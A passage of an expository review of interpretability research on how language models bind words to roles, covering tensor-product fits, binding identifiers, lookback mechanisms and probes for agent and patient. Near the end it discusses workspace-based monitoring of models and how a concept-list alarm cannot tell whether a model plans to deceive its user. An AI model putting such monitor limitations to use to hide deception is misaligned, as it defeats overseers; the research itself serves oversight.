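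They compared schemes in which each vector encodes only its own token with schemes in which it also encodes all earlier tokens. For all six tasks, the best scheme was of the second kind and used roles designed for the task, such as "second letter in the list x". Each role also specified the token whose vector held the information. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" encodes "spy" in the role "subject noun, as held at the verb", while the vector at "poet" encodes it in the role "subject noun, as held at the object noun". With vectors built this way, the model's accuracy was at most 2.36 per cent lower than with its own vectors, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

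Syntactic roles were better for vectors inside the sentence, although positions were better for vectors at the full stops. In the language tasks, two-way positions did nearly as well. The task-specific scheme also had more roles than any other in five of the six tasks, though McCoy and colleagues present evidence that this is not why it succeeded.

### Moving a word to another role

A good replacement for a whole vector doesn't show that each pair within it does its own work. The formula makes a more specific prediction. Since an encoding is a sum of pairs, we should be able to subtract one pair and add another. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", we calculate:

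new vector = old vector − W(**polite** ⊗ **object adjective**) + W(**polite** ⊗ **subject adjective**)

The model should then behave as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Unlike an interchange intervention, which takes its replacement from another run, this intervention uses the formula to alter the existing vector without replacing all of it.

McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. This average covers edits that change a filler as well as edits that change a role. For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this kind worked 97.8 per cent of the time. The role-changing edits described in the paper include the following:

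| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Exchange two numbers in an arithmetic expression | 0.978 |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

Exchanging two numbers is informative only if the answer should change. In 7 + −6 × 3, exchanging 7 and 3 changes the answer from −11 to −39, but exchanging −6 and 3 leaves it at −11 whether or not the edit works. Moving a relative clause is more informative because it can change a verb as well as the word order. If "who helps the doctor" moves from a singular noun to a plural one, "helps" has to become "help". An edit that produces the correct verb form has changed a later step that depends on the role.

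Changing a word's role required editing many vectors. When the researchers edited only the vector of the word they wanted to move, accuracy dropped substantially. Filler-changing edits worked almost as well with this restriction as without it. In GPT-OSS, then, a word's identity seems to be stored mostly in its own vector, while its role seems to be spread across that vector and those of later words. This is compatible with the causal criterion drawn from Evans's example.

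### Position or structure?

The edits might work simply by changing a word's position in the sentence. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits such as these:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

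In both pairs, "popular" moves from fifth position to eighth. But in the first pair it starts in a phrase that modifies the subject and ends in the object, while in the second it starts in the object and ends in a phrase that modifies the object. If only position mattered, the vector that makes the first change should also make the second.

It didn't. For sentences like these in the present-tense task, each edit always worked on its own kind of sentence and never on the other. The results were less clear for sentences with relative clauses. When the researchers moved an adjective towards the start of such sentences, the right edits worked at least 98 per cent of the time, but the wrong ones also worked 39 and 61 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS is evidently sensitive to grammatical structure in all these cases, but in some of them its encoding of a word's role may depend partly on position,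 or the encodings of two roles may overlap.

### Are the roles reusable parts?

None of these results rules out an independent vector for each pairing, such as cats-as-subject, because fitting can reduce the formula to a list of separate vectors, one per pairing. In the grids for cats and dogs, each of the four cells belongs to only one pairing, and W can map each cell to any vector. The vector for cats as subject then needn't have anything in common with the vector for cats as object.

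The fits to the simple sentences were flexible enough to allow this. The researchers used 80 nouns and 16 verbs, and gave each word and each role a vector of 100 numbers, so the vectors for all 96 words could be linearly independent, as could those for the three roles. A perfect fit therefore shows that the full stop's vector is close to a sum of separate contributions from the subject, the verb and the object, but not that "cats" contributes anything similar in different roles. Editing doesn't show this either, because we can subtract one entry in a list of pairings and add another even if the entries have no parts in common.

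McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out of the data used to fit the formula. For the letter networks, they excluded every list with A in first place, every list with B in second place, and so on up to F in sixth. They also excluded every list with A sixth from the right, every list with B fifth from the right, and so on up to F in last place. They could still fit a vector for A from its other positions, and a vector for first place from other letters. If the network builds its encodings from reusable parts, multiplying those two vectors should roughly give the encoding for A in first place. If each pairing has an unrelated vector, the remaining data contain no information about the missing one.

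Guessing can do well on this test when few pairs are missing. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the pairs for A, C and D are missing from the data. The formula can place M, Q and W, which leaves A, C and D for the three empty places. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, so a random arrangement is right one time in six. With n missing pairs the chance is 1/n!, which is 100 per cent for one pair, 50 per cent for two, about 4 per cent for four and about 0.14 per cent for six. Only lists with several missing pairs therefore provide much evidence.

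On those lists, the formula did much better than guessing for every combination of architecture and task except the standard transformers that interleaved letters. It also beat guessing at the full stops of all seven language models, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. As a check, the researchers applied the method to networks they had built by hand. It succeeded on missing pairs for the networks that combined fillers and roles systematically and failed for the others.

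This is the study's best evidence that trained networks use roles as reusable parts. Unfortunately, arithmetic is an exception, and the question about argument order began with operations on numbers. The exception doesn't show that GPT-OSS stores each pairing of a digit and a role separately, since noise could also make the formula fail. But the successful edits to arithmetic expressions can't show whether it does, because they would work either way.

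The networks were trained on the missing pairs, which the researchers left out only when fitting the formula. The test is therefore about how a network encodes combinations that were in its training data. Networks often do badly on new combinations, such as a noun used as an object when it appeared only as a subject in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop systematic encodings only for the combinations they are trained on. They compare this to word2vec, an older method that learns a separate vector for each word. Its vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is reportedly close to its vector for "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training data, training could not have made its vector fit that pattern.

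### Roles without names

Suppose a researcher swaps the labels "subject" and "object" in every sentence, so that for "cats chase dogs" she lists "cats" as the object and "dogs" as the subject. The formula fits just as well, because the fitting can give the role she calls "object" the vector it would otherwise have given to "subject", and vice versa.

This holds for any consistent renaming. Let π assign a new name to each role ρ, with no two roles receiving the same name, and let each renamed role keep its old vector, so that **r**′<sub>π(ρ)</sub> = **r**<sub>ρ</sub>. Then for every filler

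**f** ⊗ **r**′<sub>π(ρ)</sub> = **f** ⊗ **r**<sub>ρ</sub>

Both sets of names therefore give the same sum for every input, the same error of fit, and the same network output when the network receives the result. More data can't help us choose between them.

If all the lists have the same length, counting from the left and counting from the right are two ways of naming the same roles. In a list of five, the second item from the left is always the fourth from the right. The two schemes become distinguishable only when the lengths vary. For example, Q is first in both Q M and Q M Z, but it is second-to-last in one and third-to-last in the other. The simple sentences have the same limitation. In "The spy helped the poet", the subject is the second word from the left and the fourth from the right, as in every sentence of that form. So the perfect fit with subject, verb and object is also a perfect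 fit with three positions. The tests on missing pairs from language models generally used fixed sentence forms too, so they can't distinguish a reusable role of subject from a reusable role of second word.

DISCOVER can therefore support a claim about which occurrences share a role, but it can't supply the role's name. "Subject" and "chaser" group words differently once there are passives, because in "dogs are chased by cats" the dogs are the subject and the cats are the chasers. A researcher can test which grouping fits better. But if she exchanges the names "chaser" and "chased" throughout, the grouping stays the same. (The roles needn't correspond to grammar at all, since a network could use arbitrary tags, which researchers call binding identifiers.)

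The numbers in a role vector don't identify the role either. Suppose one network uses (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object, as before, and a second network swaps them. The grid [1 0 / 0 1] then stands for "cats chase dogs" in the first network and "dogs chase cats" in the second. If the later layers of each network read the columns accordingly, both networks give the same answers to every question. Given "cats chase dogs", both record the cats as the chasers, so their argument structures are not opposite. They differ only in which column they use for each role.

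We have to look at what the later layers do with a column to find out whether it belongs to the subject. When GPT-OSS puts a sentence into the present tense, it has to choose between a singular and a plural verb, depending on the subject. A researcher could change the filler of one role from a singular noun to a plural one and see whether the main verb changes. If it does, and changing the filler of the other role has no effect on that verb, she has a reason, independent of how she labelled the data, to call the first role the subject.

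## How do language models find the value bound to a variable?

Suppose a language model reads "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key. Who has the key?" and answers "Bob". In principle it could find the answer in at least three ways:

- By order: the key is in the second pair, so the answer is the second person.
- By partner: the answer is whichever person the model has marked as going with "key".
- By pointer: the model stored a reference to "Bob" alongside "key", and the question retrieves it.

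These differ in what the model carries to the point where it answers, which is "second pair", "key" or a reference to "Bob". All three give the right answer on any ordinary prompt of this kind, so researchers have to look inside to tell them apart. (The key works like a variable here and Bob like its value. If the question were "What does Bob have?", it would be the other way round.)

### Matching tags

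An influential account comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They mainly studied LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta. A typical prompt says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair a binding identifier, an abstract tag, and adds a vector for that tag to each member of the pair:

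vector at the k-th name = **f**(name) + **b**<sub>name</sub>(k)

vector at the k-th country = **f**(country) + **b**<sub>country</sub>(k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his. Adding labels failed for "cats chase dogs" because everything went into one sum, but here the tag added at "Bob" stays in that word's vector.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over 500 samples. They then swapped the tags of the two countries by adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's. If the account is right, the model should now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. They did the same with the names, and then with names and countries together. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

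| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Names and countries | 97% | 99% |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The last row shows that it doesn't matter which pair has which tag, as long as both members of a pair have matching tags. Swapping both sets of tags only renames the pairs, much as consistently renaming roles leaves a tensor product unchanged.

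The tags also seem fairly general. In prompts with three pairs, the researchers replaced the tags with estimated ones. Accuracy was 88 per cent with tags estimated from the same task, 87 per cent with tags from prompts that list all the names before all the countries, and 71 per cent with tags from a task about coloured shapes. Chance was 33 per cent. Every sufficiently large model they tried from the LLaMA and Pythia families used such tags. On one question-answering task, however, the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

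A shared tag records that Bob and Thailand belong together. It doesn't have to record which lives in the other, because Bob is a person and Thailand is a country. So these experiments are about which items form a pair, and they don't show how a model records argument places that either item could fill.

### What does a tag record?

Feng and Steinhardt also altered the signals that encode each vector's position in the text. The model's answers hardly changed, even when they made two names appear to have traded places. Order may still play a part in binding, because a tag can mean "second" and keep that meaning when its vector moves.

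The method used to estimate the tags suggests that the answers depended mostly on order. Averaging over many prompts cancels whatever depends on a particular partner, such as a record that France goes with Alice. This leaves mostly the difference between countries mentioned second and those mentioned first, and exchanging that alone reversed nearly every answer.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested for order more directly. In one of their stories, Bob might fill a bottle with beer, and then Carla might fill a cup with coffee, neither aware of what the other did. The researchers asked the model what Carla believes the cup contains. A second story puts Carla and her cup first and changes the drinks, so that the answer is tea. In interchange interventions on Llama-3-70B, the researchers replaced the final token's vector in the first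 story with its vector from the second, one layer at a time.

When the vector was replaced at about layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector held the word itself. Replacing it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the first story, as tea is in the second, so at those layers the vector carries something like "first drink" and the model has not yet retrieved the word.

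Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback. The model copies a reference to two places. One copy, the address, goes next to information that may be needed later, and the other, the pointer, goes to the place where the model will need it. An attention head compares the pointer with the addresses and brings forward the information stored beside the one that matches. To answer a question about Carla and the cup, Llama-3-70B uses two lookbacks:

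1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors for the characters and objects carry labels for their order. The model copies these to the drinks, where they show up in layers 33 to 38, and also to the final token.
2. The labels for Carla and the cup at the final token match those at the coffee, so the model retrieves the label "second drink".
3. Between layers 52 and 56, that label leads to the word "coffee".

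Another experiment shows why both copies matter. Some stories include a sentence about whether one character can see what the other does. The researchers tried to change the model's answer by replacing vectors with those from a story in which the character can see. Replacing the vectors of that sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but the two together did. We should expect this if a new address doesn't match an old pointer, and it resembles the failure when only the names' tags changed.

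Each experiment used 80 stories that the model answered correctly, and all of them involved just two characters with one object each.

### Longer lists

A list of two pairs has no middle. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, argue that this is why earlier studies found that models rely on order. They used lists of up to 20 groups and designed pairs of prompts on which the three ways of finding the answer come apart. The following pair works in the same way as theirs:

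| Place in list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann has the cup | Bob has the cup |
| 2 | Bob has the key | Ann has the map |
| 3 | Cal has the map | Cal has the key |
| 4 | Dee has the pen | Dee has the pen |
| Question | What does Dee have? | What does Ann have? |

The researcher takes the vector at the final token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and puts it into the run on the first prompt. If the vector carries "second pair", the model should answer "key". If it carries "Ann", the answer should be "cup", and if it carries a pointer to "map", the answer should be "map". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive, respectively. If the replacement does nothing, the model should still answer "pen".

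"Map" is also the right answer to the second prompt, so the vector could already have contained the word. To test this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word that didn't appear in the first. The model then didn't give that word. It did when they made the same replacement one layer later, so it was able to name an item absent from the first prompt. At the earlier layer, the vector must have held a pointer that had no target in the first prompt.

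They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks, and tested two of those models on all ten tasks. The tasks ranged from objects in boxes to Python dictionaries. With 20 groups, order controlled the answer when it indicated the first or last group. When it indicated a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, which suggests that the order signal is imprecise in the middle.

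Which mechanism makes up for this depends on where the answer comes in its clause. A model reads from left to right, so in "Bob has the key" the vector at "key" can contain information about Bob, but the vector at "Bob" can't contain any about the key. If the question is "What does Bob have?", the model can use the lexical mechanism to look for an item marked "Bob". If the question is "Who has the key?", no person is marked "key", but the vector at "key" can hold a pointer to Bob, which the model picks up when it reads "key" again in the question. So the lexical mechanism isn't really available to a standard transformer for the question at the start of this section.

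How a model finds an item depends on the item's place in the word order, not on its role. In "The key belongs to Bob", the owner comes last, so a model should be able to find him lexically, though he has the same role as in "Bob has the key". In the Python task, the first item in each group is a variable name and the second is a person, and the pattern still depends on position in the group.

### How much each mechanism contributes

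To see how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula that gives each group *i* in the list a score:

Y<sub>i</sub> = w<sub>pos</sub> · N(i | i<sub>P</sub>, σ²) + w<sub>lex</sub> · [i = i<sub>L</sub>] + w<sub>ref</sub> · [i = i<sub>R</sub>]

Here i<sub>P</sub>, i<sub>L</sub> and i<sub>R</sub> are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. Each square bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the second and third terms each favour exactly one group. The first term is a bell curve centred on i<sub>P</sub>, so it also favours neighbouring groups. Its width σ depends on i<sub>P</sub>, and the weights w<sub>lex</sub> and w<sub>ref</sub> depend on i<sub>L</sub> and i<sub>R</sub> respectively.

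The researchers made 150 replacements for each of the 8,000 combinations of i<sub>P</sub>, i<sub>L</sub> and i<sub>R</sub> in a list of 20, and used 70 per cent of the combinations to fit the formula. For the middle item of each group, the fitted bell curve is narrow at the start of the list, widens through the middle and narrows again towards the end. The lexical and reflexive weights start low, stay level through the middle and rise at the end.

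The next table shows how well several versions predicted Gemma 2 2B's probabilities for the possible answers in a task about musicians, genres and instruments. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The columns show the answer's position in its group of three.

| Version of the formula | Answer first | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
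| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every answer equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Predicting the answer from exact position alone does worse than treating every answer as equally likely, because it puts all the probability on one group and is often wrong. However, these scores were measured after a replacement had made the mechanisms disagree. On an ordinary prompt, the mechanisms all indicate the same group, and when the researchers made two of them agree, the model consistently gave their shared answer.

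This is strong evidence that a single model uses several routes to the same answer. There is also some evidence that models mix these routes differently. On the same task, the version that used only exact position scored between 0.53 and 0.56 for Qwen2.5 7B and between 0.42 and 0.46 for Gemma. For answers that come first in their group, leaving out the reflexive mechanism lowered Qwen's score from 0.94 to 0.86 and Gemma's from 0.95 to 0.69. So Qwen seems to rely more on order and less on pointers than Gemma does. The researchers stress how similar the nine models are, and the difference is one of degree, but it is a difference in what the models use to find the answer.

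If one model used only order and another used only partners, both would still treat Bob as the owner and the key as the thing owned. The first would look up the answer by a place in the list and the second by a name, so the lookup would have a different argument, but the fact about Bob would have the same argument structure.

The difference might also show in their answers. A model that relied only on an imprecise positional signal would confuse neighbouring pairs in the middle of a long list. Adding 10,000 tokens of irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened Gemma's lexical signal and almost eliminated its positional signal for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

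### Following a chain of assignments

In a computer program, one variable can get its value from another. After b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters to find such values. Each program has 16 lines of assignments and a final line that names the variable whose value the model must find. Finding the value takes one to four steps, and the other assignments are distractions.

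The network learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answer with some number |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Answer with the number on line 1, or sometimes line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | from 99% to over 99.9% | Follow the chain |

Guessing the number on line 1 often gives the right answer because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. This shortcut requires no binding, since it ignores which variable the question names.

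The network kept the shortcut after it had learned to follow chains. Wu and colleagues showed this with interchange interventions on pairs of programs that differed only in the number at the start of the chain. When the number was on line 1 and the chain had two or more steps, the network moved it straight to the final token in an early layer. For most other programs, the number moved along the chain in layers 6 to 9, from the right-hand side of one assignment to the right-hand side of the next, and reached the variable in the question by layer 10. So this network, too, can reach a correct answer in more than one way, depending on the program. A copy saved at step 14,000 would often agree with the finished network when the answer is on line 1, but the two would soon give different answers if tested on other programs.

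The order of the arguments matters in an assignment, since q = b gives b's value to q. But if a program never assigns the same variable twice, reading "=" as ordinary equality gives the same answers. The three assignments above would then mean that z, q, b and 8 are all equal, regardless of the order of the two sides. High accuracy on such programs therefore doesn't show that a network distinguishes the two sides.

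The interventions are more informative because they show the number moving in one direction along the chain. The network also records variable names and numbers separately. Ten directions in its internal vectors predicted the number on a line, and 26 predicted the variable. Replacing only the first set changed the number as intended 92 per cent of the time, and replacing only the second changed the variable as intended 87 per cent of the time. One attention head in layer 8 helped with both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests that the network reuses part of its procedure.

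### Order in a picture

Models that answer questions about pictures seem to number the objects in them, even though a picture doesn't present its objects in any order. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied five models that combine a vision encoder, which turns the picture into a grid of tokens, with a language model that processes those tokens. In the simplest task, the picture shows three coloured squares in a row or column, and the model must name the colour of the square on a given side of another.

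The researchers replaced the vector at the final token with one from a question about a different picture. When they did this in layers 20 to 22 of Qwen2-VL 7B, the model went by the place that was correct for the other picture, but named the colour at that place in the original picture. When they did it in later layers, the model named the colour from the other picture. The model finds the place before the colour, much as Llama finds "first drink" before "beer".

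Most of the information about position comes from the vision encoder, which spreads it well beyond the squares. Swapping only the tokens of the left and right squares didn't reliably change the answer, but swapping whole strips did, when the strips included the background.

They then removed this information by replacing each square with one of the same colour from the centre of another picture, and the background with that of an empty picture. Accuracy dropped but stayed above chance. Exchanging only the squares in the middle layers now changed the answer, so the language model had evidently built its own record of their order. This record is a backup that is hard to detect while the main source is working. Two models, one with a backup and one without, could answer alike on ordinary pictures and even respond alike to some interventions.

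A record of which item is first, second and third can be used to work out "left of" and "right of" equally well, so it gives us no reason to say that the model represents one relation rather than its converse.

Cui and colleagues also tried to strengthen the encoder's signal in photographs by adding the directions their probes used to detect place. This corrected 54.5 per cent of Qwen2-VL 2B's mistakes and 40.2 per cent of Gemma 3 4B's, compared with 13.1 and 9.6 per cent for random directions. It isn't obvious why this works, because they added the same vectors to every image token, which can't by itself mark one object as being on the left. The improvement shows that these directions matter, but the exchanges of strips are better evidence about what they represent.

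### One screen, three outcomes

All these studies look for similarities between models at least as much as for differences. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) directly compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Each uses about a billion parameters per token, though OLMoE selects them from a total of seven billion. The models are told where two people live and then asked about one of them.

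In each model, Xu picked the five attention heads whose attention to the correct city stood out most. These heads look like the ones that retrieve the answer. Xu then replaced their outputs with averages, and did the same with heads that attend to the previous token and with random heads from the same layers as the original five.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before any change | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
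| Prompts on which it favours the right city over the other | 73.2% | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| Change in accuracy without the screened heads (points) | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Without the previous-token heads | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Without random heads | −7.6 | +6.0 | about −6 |

Pythia performed much better without the five screened heads, each of which lowered its performance. Four of these heads attended mainly to the first token of the text. In OLMo, the screened heads helped as a group, although individually three helped, one hurt and one had no effect. In OLMoE, they mattered little more than random heads, and the previous-token heads mattered far more. The same attention pattern therefore had three different causal roles, so seeing a head attend to the right city tells us little about whether the model uses that head.

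Pythia answers differently from the other two, so it can't be an example of the same behaviour with different binding. OLMo and OLMoE match more closely, at least in how often they favour the right city. The three models are closest in Xu's test of name completion, which uses prompts like the one about Mary and John. All three favour the right name over the wrong one at least 99.6 per cent of the time. Yet Pythia depends most on previous-token heads, OLMo on heads that attend to the repeated name, and OLMoE on heads that attend to the correct name. Removing the previous-token heads lowers Pythia's accuracy by 82 points but raises OLMo's by 6 and OLMoE's by 26.

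This is good evidence that models can share a preference but depend on different kinds of attention head. Their behaviour doesn't match exactly, because OLMoE's top answer is the right name only 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent for the others. The models also differ in design or training data, and Xu tested only one training run of each, so another run of the same model might give a different result.

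It is weaker evidence that the models bind differently. Two kinds of attention head can carry the same information, and Xu didn't test whether each model finds a city by order, by partner or by pointer. With only two people in each prompt, all three models could be relying on order.

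## Do language models represent who did what to whom?

Binding identifiers can pair Bob with Thailand, but pairing two animals wouldn't record which one punched the other. To understand "the tiger punched the panther", a reader has to work out which animal is the agent (the one that performs the action) and which is the patient (the one acted on). Linguists call agent and patient thematic or semantic roles.

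English offers several clues to the agent, but none is reliable by itself:

| Sentence | First noun | Subject of the verb | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther | tiger | tiger | tiger |
| The panther was punched by the tiger | panther | panther | tiger |
| It was the panther that the tiger punched | panther | tiger | tiger |
| The tiger was punched by the panther | tiger | tiger | panther |

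Simple active sentences can't show whether a probe has found the agent, the subject or the first noun. Passive sentences separate the agent from the subject, and sentences like the third one separate the subject from the first noun. A reader can work out who did what in "the ball was kicked by the boy" without using the grammar, because balls don't kick. A good test therefore uses events in which either participant could be the agent.

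### Same words, opposite events

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments of this kind on BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. These models range from 110 million to 8 billion parameters and were trained only to predict words. The researchers compared the models' internal vectors instead of asking questions, since a model might answer wrongly because it had misunderstood the question.

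The first experiment started with 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author". The passive version, "the author was saved by the lawyer", describes the same event. The swapped version, "the author saved the lawyer", has the same syntax as the original but reverses the roles. The researchers took each sentence's vector at the full stop (or, in BERT, at a marker that stands for the whole text) and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In all four models, the original was closer to the swapped version than to the passive one.

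When people rated pairs of sentences for similarity, roles influenced their ratings more than syntax did, the opposite of the pattern in the models' vectors. People rated the passive version about as similar to the original as a paraphrase with synonyms, "the attorney rescued the writer". They rated the swapped version no more similar to the original than a sentence that differed in its words, syntax and roles.

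The vectors could still encode roles. Suppose the first number in a vector reflects syntax and the second shows which person is the agent, so that two sentences with opposite roles have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, yet the second number identifies the agent perfectly. Denning and colleagues therefore then looked for roles in any part of the vectors.

### Twelve ways to give someone milk

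The second experiment used sentences about giving, such as "The man gave the woman the milk", which also appeared as "The woman was given the milk by the man". Each of the 50 sets of sentences had 12 structures, with two versions of every structure, one with the man as the giver and one with the woman. A linear classifier received the difference between two sentences' vectors and had to decide whether the roles were the same or reversed. The researchers trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures. This made it harder for the classifier to succeed by using a shortcut, such as checking whether the nouns had changed places and only one sentence contained "by".

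Most accuracies were below 60 per cent; guessing would give 50. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged somewhere between 59 and 67 per cent, but its accuracy ranged from 32 to 99.5 per cent depending on which structures were tested. For comparison, about 70 per cent of people rated pairs with matching roles as more similar than pairs with reversed roles.

These low scores are weak evidence that the models don't represent roles, because a linear classifier is poorly suited to the task. Suppose one number in the vector is 1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's number from the other's gives 0 if the roles match, and either 2 or −2 if they are reversed. No single cut-off puts 0 on one side and both 2 and −2 on the other, so the classifier can succeed only if the order of subtraction happens to give all reversed pairs the same sign. Denning and colleagues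 acknowledge that the vectors might encode roles non-linearly, or that the information might be at other tokens.

They found clearer evidence in BERT's attention heads. A classifier using only the attention weights between the main words of each sentence reached 79 per cent accuracy with the best of the 144 heads, and its accuracy hardly changed when the two sentences had very different syntax. In that head, for most of the structures, the verb attended more to the giver than to the recipient, and the recipient attended more to the giver than vice versa. The researchers tested only BERT because the other three models can't attend to later words.

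Denning and colleagues didn't test whether this head affects what BERT predicts, and Xu's experiments on cities suggest that we can't tell from an attention pattern alone.

### Decodable and used

A role is decodable if a researcher can recover it from a network's internal state. The network uses the role if its later steps depend on the information about it in that state. Suppose a waiter writes every order twice, sends one copy to the kitchen and puts the other in a drawer. An inspector can learn who ordered the fish from the drawer copy, but changing that copy won't affect what anyone is served.

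Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, investigated both questions in small transformers they had trained on Wikipedia articles. The models had 0.4 to 57 million parameters, not counting their word vectors. Each model had to mark the words in a sentence that answered a question such as "Who took a walk?". The score measures the overlap between the marked words and the correct ones, with 100 as a perfect match.

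| What the researchers trained on the questions | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors and output step, with random layers in between | 24.2 | 26.1 |
| Word vectors and output step, with the layers learned from Wikipedia | 36.4 | 44.7 |
| The whole model | 44.6 | 65.8 |

The difference between the first two rows shows that the layers gained some information about roles by learning to predict words. The scores should be read with caution, though, because even the random layers in the first row achieved more than half of the smallest model's score in the second.

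Griffiths and Musolesi then deleted neurons that responded selectively to agents. These neurons were important to the task in the small models but interfered with it in the large ones, whereas neurons that responded to times were important at every size. We therefore can't infer whether a neuron helps the model with the task from the fact that it responds to agents.

Under the causal criterion drawn from Evans's example, swapping the recorded agent and patient should reverse the answers to both "Who treated someone?" and "Who needed treatment?". The role edits in GPT-OSS provide this kind of evidence, at least for phrases that move between subject and object.

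### Does the workspace contain roles?

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) identifies, for each token in a model's vocabulary, an internal direction that on average makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The paper uses the term "J-space" for the part of an activation vector that a few of these directions can reproduce, and argues that this part acts as a workspace for information the model can report and use in reasoning.

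Reading this workspace produces a list of words, which may include concepts the model hasn't mentioned in its output. Gurnee and colleagues propose using such lists to help monitor models, but they point out that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how these concepts are related. They leave open whether the workspace also records roles.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses two sentences to explain why this matters, "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model". Both reduce to the same list of concepts, "model, user, plan, deceive". Suppose that in a thousand conversations, the user plans to deceive the model in ten and the model plans to deceive the user in one other. An alarm triggered by those four concepts would go off in all eleven, but the model would be planning to deceive the user in only one of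 them.

This may be acceptable for some purposes. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a reviewer invited by Anthropic expects the method to be useful but limited, for example as a source of hypotheses about unusual behaviour. An investigator with a hypothesis can then read the conversation to find out who is deceiving whom, if the text reveals it.

Dawlah and colleagues tested whether a language model represents who did what to whom, using sentences about pairs of people, such as a doctor and a nurse. They made each person the agent in half the sentences and the patient (the one acted on) in the other half, and separately varied whether that person came first or second. After each sentence, the model had to complete "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The".

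| Sentence | Doctor's role | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | agent | 99.4% | 0.02% |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | agent | 99.5% | 0.02% |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | patient | 26.7% | 72.6% |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | patient | 8.5% | 90.9% |

The main experiments used three pairs of people and four constructions: active and passive sentences, clefts ("it was the doctor who..."), relative clauses, and sentences about giving. This made 2,400 sentences for each of three models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only the last had extra training to follow instructions.

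The researchers trained linear probes to recover the role from the vector at the end of the sentence, taken about three quarters of the way through each model's layers. The table gives the probes' accuracy on pairs of people that were also in their training data.

| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
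| Everything except the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| A random part with as many dimensions as the workspace | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| The workspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

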